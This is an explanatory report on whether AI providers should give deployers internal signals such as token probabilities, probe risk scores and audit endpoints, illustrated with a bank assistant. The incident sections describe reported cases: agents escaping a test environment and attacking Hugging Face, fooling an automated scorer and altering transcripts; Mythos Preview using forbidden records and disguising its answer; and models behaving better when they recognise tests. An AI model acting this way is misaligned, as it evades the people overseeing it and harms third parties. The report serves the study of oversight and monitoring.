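# Should AI providers give outside governance tools signals from inside their models?

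## What outside governance tools see, and what a model computes

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, estimating at each step which piece should come next. Most organisations that use these models don't run them themselves. A *provider*, such as OpenAI or Google, keeps the model and its *weights* on its own machines. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone would need them to run a copy of the model. A *deployer*, such as a bank or a hospital, sends requests to the provider through a programming interface, builds the replies into its own product and is responsible for what that product does. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses a tribunal ruling that held an airline liable for its chatbot.

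The *external governance layer* is the software and people outside the provider that check, block, log or audit what the model does. They work almost entirely from the model's text. The provider's machines compute much more than that text, and the provider could share some of it as *internal-state telemetry*, meaning any signal computed from the model's internal state and sent with the reply. To judge such a signal, one needs to know roughly where in the computation it arises.

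### From a customer's question to a reply

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant whether she can repay a fixed-rate loan early without a fee. The bank's software adds its standing instructions, and perhaps a page of the loan's terms, to her question and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the provider.

The provider's software cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "fee" come to reflect that the fee is on a fixed-rate loan. An *activation* is the list for one token at one layer. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation would compute about 655 million of these numbers while processing a thousand-token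 prompt.

At the top of the stack the model turns the latest activation into *logits*, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

For simplicity, suppose only three tokens could be the first word of the reply: "Yes" with a logit of 5, "No" with 4 and "Only" with 2. Their probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Interfaces that report a token's probability usually give its natural logarithm, or *logprob*, which is −0.35 for "Yes". The *entropy*, −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how spread out the whole distribution is. Here it is 0.71. It would be zero if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three shared it equally.

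The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The customer reads "Yes, you can repay early" and cannot tell that "No" had a probability of about one in four. The figure 0.705 is the probability of a word, not the probability that she owes no fee. The bank could read it as the chance that the answer is correct only if it had been *calibrated*, which means adjusting stated confidence to match the share of cases that turn out right.

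The provider could record every stage of this computation: the prompt's tokens, the activations at each layer, the full set of logits, the probabilities and the token picked. Outside tools usually receive only the text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) formalizes this. It writes S for the system's whole internal state and defines an observation model as a function O that determines what an outside supervisor sees of S. Under text-only observation, O(S) = r, where r is the response string. An interface that also returns token probabilities is not text-only. Mason and Anand treat the text-only limit as a design choice by providers, since no technical constraint forces it.

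### Probes and features

People can't interpret raw activations by reading them. One tool for interpreting them is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property. The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This takes very little computation compared with running the model. The bank might want a probe that detects whether the model is treating a sentence in an uploaded document as an instruction. If the provider reports the probe's output to indicate the risk in a request or response, that output is an *activation-based risk score*.

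Probes can recover fairly specific information from inside a model. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) describes probes by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt that sort the activations at single tokens into categories such as names and occupations. A further procedure links the items that belong together into propositions such as "Greg works as a nurse". The team trained the probes on simple English templates, and the method also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In tests with prompt injections (instructions planted in the material a model reads), hidden backdoors and gender bias, the propositions were more faithful to the input than the model's own answers. Sisodia classes the technique as research, not production use.

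A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as loan repayment or flattery. Calculating how strongly a feature is present in a given activation again involves multiplying and adding. To build a probe, someone chooses a property first and trains the probe to detect it. Researchers usually find features by breaking activations down into many parts and then working out what each part represents, so features are better suited to questions nobody thought of in advance.

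### Who watches from outside

Most oversight by deployers happens at what Stanley, in *Anthropic's Activation Oracles*, describes as the edges of the model: prompt instructions, output filters, other models that score responses, and points where a person must approve. Stanley complains that in long workflows, where a model plans, calls tools and reads documents, each added checker raises cost and delay faster than it raises assurance. He gives no measurements to support this judgement, though the part about cost will seem plausible to anyone who has used one language model to check another.

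At the bank, the governance layer might include a gateway. If the assistant can move money, it does so by emitting a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs, such as a transfer function with an amount and a payee. The gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system and refuses any transfer above a limit or to an unknown account. A compliance log stores prompts, replies, tool calls and model versions so that staff can reconstruct an incident. The bank or its regulator appoints an auditor, who sends test prompts and reads samples from the log.

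These tools are all useful, but they depend on the violation showing up in the text. A transfer under the limit to a known payee goes through the gateway whether the model gave that payee a probability of 0.99 or picked it narrowly over another customer's account. Changes at the provider are even harder to catch. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund that trades on a licensed model it doesn't control, and point out that an upgrade by the vendor could shift the fund's returns without setting off any of its alerts.

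Outside tools can have different levels of access, however, and even access well short of the weights can help considerably. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a trading rule and, at a known time, made it six times as sensitive to costs. A monitor that used only the observed costs and decisions took 55 periods to raise its first alarm, while one that could also re-run the rule on altered inputs took 7. Neither monitor had access to weights or internal state. The experiment isolates the effect of adding one kind of query, but its figures do not carry over to language models because the data were synthetic and the rule was a simple formula.

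Better signals are useful only if someone is there to receive them. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings reported a formal governance policy.

### Three signals a provider could add

Stanley advises companies negotiating with providers to ask for risk scores, reports on features and restricted audit interfaces, even when raw activations are unavailable. Together with token probabilities, these reduce to three options.

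| Option | What the provider sends out | Who computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probabilities | The probability of each output token and perhaps of a few alternatives, or one confidence figure for the whole answer | The provider computes the probabilities; the provider or the deployer calibrates them against checked answers |
| Activation-based risk scores | One number per request or response for each named risk | The provider, by running probes on the activations |
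| Audit endpoints | Answers to an approved outsider's questions about internals, for example which features were active in a given response | The provider's systems, on a query that the auditor chooses |

None of these requires handing over the model's weights. The weights are effectively the model itself and are the same for every request, whereas each signal in the table describes one request or a set that an auditor has chosen. The provider computes the signal on its own hardware and sends out a few numbers or a short answer. *Black-box access* usually means access to inputs and outputs only, while *white-box access* includes internals such as activations. Sisodia notes that monitoring internals gives the most faithful signal and requires white-box access. Under the three options, the provider keeps that access and shares results from it.

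A deployer can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and attaching whatever probes it likes. Stanley finds this attractive for regulated industries, but says the drawbacks include having to secure and maintain the model, and that the monitoring system itself becomes a target for attack. He also describes a kind of escrow, in which a secure enclave holds the internals and investigators can query them without removing the raw data. In the near term, he expects providers to run the monitors and share limited results, which would leave customers trusting readings they cannot check.

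### What commercial interfaces return now

OpenAI already provides token probabilities, but for a shrinking part of its model range. The response format in OpenAI's *Create a model response* includes a field for the log probability (logprob) of each output token and its leading alternatives. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request logprobs only if they set the model's reasoning effort, the amount of working it does before answering, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so a bank cannot get token probabilities from them at all. With the other three, it can get step-by-step reasoning or token probabilities, but not both in the same request.

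Google has moved in the same direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on the company's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests to two Gemini 3-series models had started returning an error that day. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Someone who appeared to be Google staff replied that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs, but gave no reason. One known risk of returning token probabilities is that enough of them can reveal part of a model's weights. Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, its reference for API responses, still lists both an average logprob and per-token values. A documented field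 therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will fill it, and anyone building on Gemini 4 would have to test whether it does.

Google's safety ratings are more extensive. Google attaches at most one rating per category of harm to each response. Each rating gives the probability and severity of harm, both as a level on a four-step scale and as a numerical score, and flags whether it led to a block. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* explains that deployers can adjust the blocking for each request. If generation stops early, a code gives the reason: a safety violation, a term on a blocklist, sensitive personal information, or text that may recite a source. If Google blocks the prompt itself, the code can identify a suspected jailbreak, which is an attempt to get the model to break its rules.

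OpenAI marks refusals as a separate type of content, which makes it possible to count them in a compliance log without interpreting sentences. It also sends something close to a governance signal. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system in which OpenAI reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions in consequential matters, such as deleting data or transferring sensitive records. A deployer can subscribe to alerts, and each alert leads to a record that gives a category of concern and an identifier for the response concerned. For some kinds of request, OpenAI can also halt the conversation, in which case the deployer's software receives an error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation".

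These alerts have considerable limits. The review runs alongside the work, so a transfer may have gone through before the alert arrives. The stated reason can be empty, particularly for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain. Requests through the older Chat Completions interface are not monitored this way, and OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

### A filter's score and a score read from activations

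Google's severity score and a probe's risk score are different kinds of evidence, even if both are 0.8 and look identical on a dashboard. Google's content filter takes text as input and produces a rating "for a piece of content", so a deployer with the same content could run its own filter and get a comparable number. The provider's filter saves the deployer work and may well be better, but it uses no input that the deployer lacks. A probe takes the model's activations as input, which the deployer does not have and cannot reconstruct.

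A model's weights and the full sequence of tokens together determine its activations, apart from small numerical variation, so activations add no information to the text for anyone who has the weights. The provider has both, but the deployer lacks the weights and often part of the token sequence. Reasoning models produce working text before their answer, and OpenAI's interface can return those reasoning tokens for use in later turns in an encrypted form that the deployer cannot read.

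OpenAI's misalignment alerts fall between the two kinds. They draw on reasoning that the deployer may be unable to read, so the deployer could not reproduce them. But OpenAI describes a review of reasoning and actions and does not mention activations. According to the part of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* that covers the earlier GPT-5.6 models, the misuse classifiers for those models also review outputs, and can pause a reply for several seconds while the model is generating it.

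When a model writes "I am 90 per cent sure", that statement is also output text, which a filter or a customer can read. Aldridge and Krawciw call such a figure declared confidence. They distinguish it from inner confidence, which software computes before the output stage, for instance from the entropy of the logits. For a bank's fraud system, they would base the emergency stop on inner confidence and never return that signal to the caller, because a fraudster can vary his transactions and learn to evade any score he can see.

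## Deciding whether text is enough

Every signal a provider adds takes engineering work and may reveal something the provider wants to keep secret, so a deployer that asks for one should be able to name a failure it cannot catch from text. Mason and Anand argue that a whole class of such failures exists, and present a proof that nobody who reads only a model's text, with a limited budget for checking it, can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. The proof consists of two theorems and a lemma about stacked judges, but a deployer can often avoid the conditions they assume.

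### A study that may not exist

In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists (world A) and declines to answer if it doesn't (world B).

Mason and Anand describe the model as a *policy*, π(r | q), which gives the probability of response r to query q. The policy counts as honest, within a margin ε, if it gives a probability of at least 1 − ε to some correct response in a world where the query has an answer, and to abstaining in a world where it has none.

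The first theorem assumes that the policy's only input is the query. The query is the same in both worlds, so the policy gives every response the same probability in both. To be honest in both, it would have to give a probability of at least 1 − ε to the correct answer and at least 1 − ε to abstaining. This is impossible whenever ε is below one half, because 2(1 − ε) is then more than 1, and the probabilities of two different responses cannot add up to more than 1. With ε = 0.1, the policy would have to give at least 0.9 to each.

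The arithmetic is correct, but the proof does not depend on the assumption that a supervisor sees only text. The policy fails because it has no information about which world it is in. Given the same weights and query, its activations, logits and entropy are the same in both worlds, so even if a provider published all of them, an auditor would not learn whether the study exists.

Real models usually contain more information than this policy, because their weights carry traces of the world that produced their training data. If many papers had discussed the Yamamoto study, a model trained in world A would differ from one trained in world B, and the difference might show in its token probabilities. This is a modest reason to want telemetry, because the signal would indicate how much information the model had to base its claim on, not whether the claim is true. The theorem still applies in full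 to a study that left no trace in the training data.

Retrieval deals with the problem more directly. Software searches a database and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the policy becomes π(r | q, d), where d stands for the documents. The documents can differ between the two worlds even though the query does not, so the proof doesn't support Mason and Anand's remark that the impossibility still holds with retrieval as long as the system exports only its response. They later concede that such a policy could, in theory, behave correctly in both worlds. They also warn that a web search may return the same fabrications the model would have produced, so the documents have to come from an independently trustworthy source. The bank's file of loan terms is such a source for questions about early repayment.

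### A supervisor who cannot afford to check

The second theorem is about whether a model with retrieval could learn to be honest. A supervisor rewards the model's responses and has a budget B for checking them. The supervisor always sees the query and the response, but sees the result of a check only if the check fits within B.

If an invented account of the Yamamoto study is plausible and impractical to check in either world, the supervisor observes the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand infer that the expected change to the model's weights is also the same, and that training therefore cannot teach the model to give this account in world A and abstain in world B. They add that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to no answer, which pushes the model towards invention.

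Equal changes in the weights do not follow from equal rewards. In common training methods, the change also depends on the model's input, which here includes documents that may differ between the worlds. A model could also learn from thousands of easily checked questions to answer only when its documents support the answer, and then do the same on questions that are harder to check. The theorem does show that the reward for this one response carries no information about the world, but it does not show that honesty cannot be learned. Mason and Anand also restrict the result to checking during deployment and set aside training data that people have ample time to check, which is an odd restriction for a theorem about learning.

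Even if these objections hold, a reviewer has to treat two cases alike when they look the same and the reviewer lacks the resources for the check that would tell them apart. How often this happens depends on how much work checking takes. Looking up a 2021 paper in a bibliographic index takes little, and Mason and Anand added such a lookup to their experiment because token entropy misled them about citations. Long documents are harder to check because their claims depend on one another, and Mason and Anand argue that the number of links to check grows faster than the number of claims. Ten claims form at most 45 pairs, but 40 claims form up to 780, so anyone reviewing a long credit memo will check only a sample.

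Adding more judges does not necessarily help. In the lemma, each judge sees only what the previous judge passed on, so its observation is a function of the previous one:

Obs_{i+1} = f_i(Obs_i).

No later judge can then draw a distinction that was missing from the first observation. If the bank has one model grade the assistant's replies and a second model audit the grades, the second is no more likely to discover whether a cited study exists. But Mason and Anand exempt cases where the second judge goes back to the original response, as well as systems that pass along retrieval records or the sources of each claim. The lemma also leaves out what a judge already knows, such as the background that lets a biochemist get more out of a sentence about mitochondria than a compliance officer would.

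A deployer can also ask the same question twenty times. Twenty replies give some information about the distribution they come from, which the single response in the proof does not. Mason and Anand discuss semantic entropy, a method by Kuhn and colleagues that groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If a model is making up Dr. Yamamoto's conclusion, it may well make up a different one each time. Mason and Anand consider semantic entropy the most sophisticated text-based method but object that it can still be gamed. It also multiplies the cost of a question, and it fails if the model repeats the same invention. Still, it requires nothing from the provider beyond ordinary replies.

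Mason and Anand conclude that users and auditors who see only a model's text cannot verify its honesty, so responsibility for that honesty rests with the system's owner. This is too strong for facts about the outside world, which a deployer with a database and a search tool can often check. It is closer to the truth for facts about the model itself, since no database records, for example, whether a model took a conversation to be a test.

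### What a model recognises but does not write

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. Auditors worry about it because a model that behaves better when tested will score higher than its behaviour with customers deserves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to measure the unstated kind in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. It ran automated audits and discarded any that mentioned evaluation or monitoring to the model. A grader then looked for stated awareness in the model's responses and reasoning from the remaining audits. To find unstated awareness, the researchers used a tool that summarises the model's activations in ordinary language, applying it just before each reply.

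The model showed no signs of awareness in 83.0% of its turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) highlights that 6.5% of turns showed awareness in the activations but not in the text, while 0.8% showed it only in the text. The remaining 0.3% showed it in both. Someone who read everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, would have caught about one in seven of the turns that showed awareness. But the activation readings also missed most of the turns in which the model stated its awareness outright, perhaps because they covered only the moment before the reply began.

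These percentages are estimates that can't be checked directly, since nobody knows independently what the model recognised. Anthropic also trained a probe on pairs of prompts with and without test framing, but it was noisy and its readings correlated only weakly with the first tool's. As a control, the first tool was run on about 2,700 turns of real coding work and flagged seven, which gives the figures some support. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in real conversations where more is at stake. Apollo also cites a figure of 16% for unstated awareness from natural language autoencoders, a later Anthropic method.

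One of the flagged cases resembles the bank's assistant. The model was playing the virtual assistant of a fictional credit union, and a user who wanted to add a beneficiary made remarks that suggested suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis-line details. In its written reasoning, the model treated the user throughout as someone who might be in distress, but the summaries of its activations described a test scored against a rubric. An auditor with only the transcript would rate this reply highly. The activations, unlike the transcript, give the auditor a reason to ask whether a real customer would get the same care, though they cannot settle the question.

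To settle it, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning of the o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic instead suppressed the activation patterns associated with evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

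Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness. Apollo would be among the recipients, and its own experiment instead supports asking for access to read and edit reasoning traces. It needed that access, which ordinary customers lack, to edit o3's reasoning, but it did not need activations. The case for activations depends mainly on Anthropic's 6.5% figure.

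Text alone can also give enough warning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the model misbehaved in none of 100 tempting scenarios but wrote in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. An auditor could have known from the transcripts alone to discount that perfect score. Anthropic's researchers used internal access to find out how much to discount it. When they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, misbehaviour rose to 8 or 9% at most, and stayed at 5% or below in most settings.

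How much written reasoning can be trusted seems to depend on the model. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning reflected its later behaviour well, though with some worrying hints about evaluation awareness. Anthropic again reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in the newer Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words.

### Monitoring and the Hugging Face incident

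In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Commentators have since cited the incident in arguments for and against monitoring what models write. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

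In that reasoning, the agents wrote openly about how to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had solved their tasks. METR found that they wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI's technical report also calls the models "highly explicit" about these attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current monitor of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

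OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, so the claim is hypothetical. It also concerns the monitor in place in August, after an investigation in which OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its detection of exactly this behaviour. Even so, the claim is believable because the agents wrote so plainly. Henry's reading that monitoring was not tried here, and so did not fail, is fair.

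An earlier alert to staff might not have been enough, however. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended, unusual use of credentials triggered the alert that led to the discovery. Monitoring of actions caught the agents, but only after people had passed over earlier signs.

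The case against relying on transcripts comes from METR's finding that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. At least 96 transcripts showed clear evidence of alteration. In the cases METR found, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command, always as a small and obvious test. Where agents explained themselves, they were targeting the automated scorer, not a human reader. METR could not rule out having missed subtler alterations. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so either the monitors read a different record or the two accounts conflict.

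Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found this analysis "often missing key details, wrong" or hard to understand. Fortune takes this as a sign that monitoring written reasoning may not work well, but reconstructing a week of activity by hundreds of agents is much harder than noticing that one of them has announced a plan to break into another company. METR's experience with a malicious change to Hugging Face's code is more troubling. The agent that submitted the change gave it an innocent description, and the AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the act was malicious.

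The incident does not show whether probes would have done better. Henry searched both reports and found no mention of activations. The available evidence suggests that written reasoning would probably have been enough to catch these agents, if someone had monitored it and acted on what they found. That may not hold for other models. METR suggests that the agents left their reasoning undisguised partly because OpenAI tries not to train on it, and a deployer cannot confirm that a provider follows such a policy. OpenAI's customers could not have read the reasoning anyway because it was encrypted, so a warning based on it would also have to come from the provider.

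### A short test for deployers

A deployer can decide whether text is enough for its own product by listing the failures it fears and marking whether each would show in the text, in a reasoning trace, in actions, or only inside the model. A single failure can leave traces in several places. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview had orders not to read certain database records, but ran a broader search than it intended and got the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion. The submitted answer looked normal, but the database log contained the search, and the written reasoning contained the plan to make the margin look "tight but not implausibly tight". The activations added evidence that the original search was an accident.

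For the bank's assistant, a first attempt might look like this.

| Failure | In the text | In a reasoning trace | In actions | Only inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a fee that is not in the loan terms | Yes, if software compares the reply with the terms | Sometimes | No | Nothing essential |
| Pays the wrong one of two known payees | Only if the reply names the payee | Sometimes | Yes, if the gateway compares the transfer with the customer's request | How close the choice was |
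| Uses records it was told not to read | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, in the database log | Whether it meant to |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in an uploaded document | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, but perhaps too late | Possibly a sign before it acts |
| Guesses where no record exists to check | Partly, through repeated sampling | Sometimes | No | How uncertain each word was |
| Behaves well because it recognises an audit | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Most cases, on Anthropic's figures |

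The bank should then cross out every mark it cannot use, such as a reasoning trace that the provider withholds or evidence that would arrive after the money has left. An action log is little help if the assistant can alter it, so the bank should keep that log on its own gateway.

The first three failures need better comparisons and logs, which the bank can build without the provider's help. An activation-based risk score might help with the hidden instruction, provided it arrives before the transfer goes through. Token probabilities might help with the unverifiable guess, once the bank has tried repeated sampling and found it too slow or too expensive. Only an auditor needs to know whether the model recognised an audit, and only for the sessions in that audit, so there is little reason to request that signal with every reply.

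Before it approaches the provider, the bank can plant a few examples of each failure in a test copy of the assistant and see which of its existing tools catch them. This won't work for the last row, because the model may recognise the planted example as a test.

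## Reporting token probabilities as calibrated confidence

Some of the bank assistant's answers will be guesses that no one can check against a record. For these, the bank wants a number its staff can use to judge how far to trust the answer. The provider has already computed a probability for every token it sent, but someone has to combine those probabilities into one number per answer, then adjust that number until it matches how often such answers turn out to be right.

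### From logits to one number per answer

The softmax formula has a more general form, with a temperature T that divides every logit:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A temperature above 1 brings the logits closer together, which flattens the distribution. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 104 and 102 would give the same probabilities.

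Deployers often change the temperature to make replies more or less varied. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) defines logprobs at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the software uses to pick tokens. An interface that applied the deployer's temperature first would report different numbers for the same model and prompt.

For a reply of n tokens, y_1 to y_n, to a prompt x, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities:

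p(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}).

This product shrinks as replies get longer. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain, researchers therefore often take its nth root, which is the exponential of the mean logprob. The three usual summaries are:

- mean logprob = (1/n) Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})
- mean entropy = (1/n) Σ_t H_t, where H_t is the entropy at token t
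- peak entropy = max_t H_t

A logprob describes only the token that the software picked, while entropy takes in every token it could have picked.

Suppose the reply "Yes, you can repay early" has six tokens, counting the comma, with probabilities of 0.705, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product is 0.57, its sixth root is 0.91 and the mean logprob is −0.094. The sixth root looks reassuring even though "Yes", the token that decided the answer, had a probability of only 0.705. The later tokens are probable largely because "Yes" is already in place. If the model had only two candidates at each later step, the mean entropy would be 0.25 and the peak, at the first word, would be 0.71. The peak falls on the doubtful word here, but in another reply it might fall on a harmless choice between "repay" and "settle".

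Measuring only the tokens that contain the answer often makes more sense. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) takes the peak entropy over the numbers a model computes and ignores the words around them. The bank could do the same with the digits of a fee. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) removes special control tokens before averaging logprobs. These tokens mark things like the end of a message and can have a logprob of exactly zero. Adding four tokens with a logprob of zero to the bank's six would raise the averaged probability from 0.91 to 0.94 without changing the answer.

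Most interfaces that return token probabilities give them for only a few alternatives at each position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented maximums of 20 for OpenAI, Gemini and DeepSeek and five for Alibaba's Qwen. Some models return fewer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return up to 20, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five, and only in some configurations, and Anthropic's Claude models have never returned any. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

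A deployer that sees only five alternatives can compute a lower bound on the entropy but not the full value, because every missing token would add something to the sum. It also has to know whether the five figures are the model's original probabilities. If they are, and they add up to 0.60, the other 0.40 belongs to tokens that the interface left out. If the provider has rescaled them to add up to 1, a token with an original probability of 0.30 appears as 0.50. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) uses such interfaces to estimate how often a model gives a particular answer. When the probabilities are the original ones, it counts missing tokens as zero, which gives a cautious estimate. When they have been rescaled, it instead asks the model repeatedly and counts the answers.

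### Matching confidence to results

Calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that turn out right, is a property of a set of answers, so nobody can check it on one reply. The most common measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts N answers into bins B_m by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's accuracy and its mean confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

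Say the bank checks 200 answers. Of the 100 with a confidence of 0.9, 70 are right, a gap of 0.20. Of the 100 with a confidence of 0.6, 55 are right, a gap of 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

A signal can have a low ECE without being useful. Of the 200 answers, 125 were right, so a provider could report 0.625 for every answer and get an ECE of zero, but this wouldn't help the bank choose which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe two other standard measures. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and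 1 for perfect separation.

| Confidence reported for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| 0.625 for every answer | 0 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.229 | 0.58 |

Calibration improved the Brier score here but left the AUC at 0.58, because it changed the confidence scores without changing their order. If wrong answers have the same confidence as right ones, calibration will make that confidence more accurate but can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

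*Temperature scaling* is the usual fix. The provider, or a deployer with its own checked answers, finds the single temperature that makes the known results most probable. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) fits a temperature this way and compares it with isotonic regression, a more flexible method that maps confidence to accuracy with a curve that never falls. In the bank's example, applying a temperature of 2.5 to the odds of each answer being right turns 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.6 into 0.54, which lowers the ECE from 0.125 to 0.008.

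A deployer can use temperature scaling without seeing any logits. The difference between two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their logits, so for a yes-or-no question the two logprobs are enough. But a single temperature applies the same correction everywhere, so it can't fix a model that is overconfident about mortgage rules and underconfident about fees.

### What entropy adds to a checking budget

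Mason and Anand also tested how much token entropy helps someone who can check only some of a model's answers. They wrote 200 questions, half of which had known answers, including 20 about facts that sound made up, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. Of the 100 questions with no known answer, 25 asked about invented people or papers, 25 about invented historical events, 25 about the future or private matters, and 25 about fabricated citations.

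Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) answered every question, giving 800 answers. Mason and Anand ranked the answers by different rules, checked the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and replaced any fabrication they found with an admission that the system could not answer. The table shows the resulting accuracy over all the answers.

| Rule for choosing what to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
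|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Answer length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Token entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

The experiment did not include random checking as a baseline, but one can be calculated. If each error found counts as corrected, random checks would raise accuracy to about 78.2% at the smallest budget (10%) and 83.1% at the largest (30%). At 10%, checkers using length did barely better than chance, while those using entropy found about a quarter of all the errors. At 30%, checkers using entropy found about 60% of the errors and those using length about 49%. Across all budgets, accuracy was between 2.5 and 3.9 percentage points higher with entropy than with length.

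That is a real gain, and exporting entropy added only about 2.4% to the cost of running the models. But the comparison may overstate entropy's advantage. Mason and Anand selected the test set so that right and wrong answers within each category had similar lengths, which weakens the rule they compared entropy with. They also didn't test repeated sampling, the strongest method available to a deployer that sees only text. And Qwen3, one of the four models tested, graded the answers that simple text matching couldn't settle, although one of the two researchers reviewed 80 of those grades and agreed with 75.

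The entropy signal had an AUC of 0.757, compared with at most 0.70 for any text feature or combination of them. This figure measures how well entropy separated questions that had answers from questions that had none, not how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. It also depends on knowing whether high or low entropy indicates fabrication, and the paper contradicts itself on this. One caption describes plausible inventions as high in entropy, while another describes fabricated responses as having lower entropy. The bank would have to find out which holds for its own assistant before using the signal.

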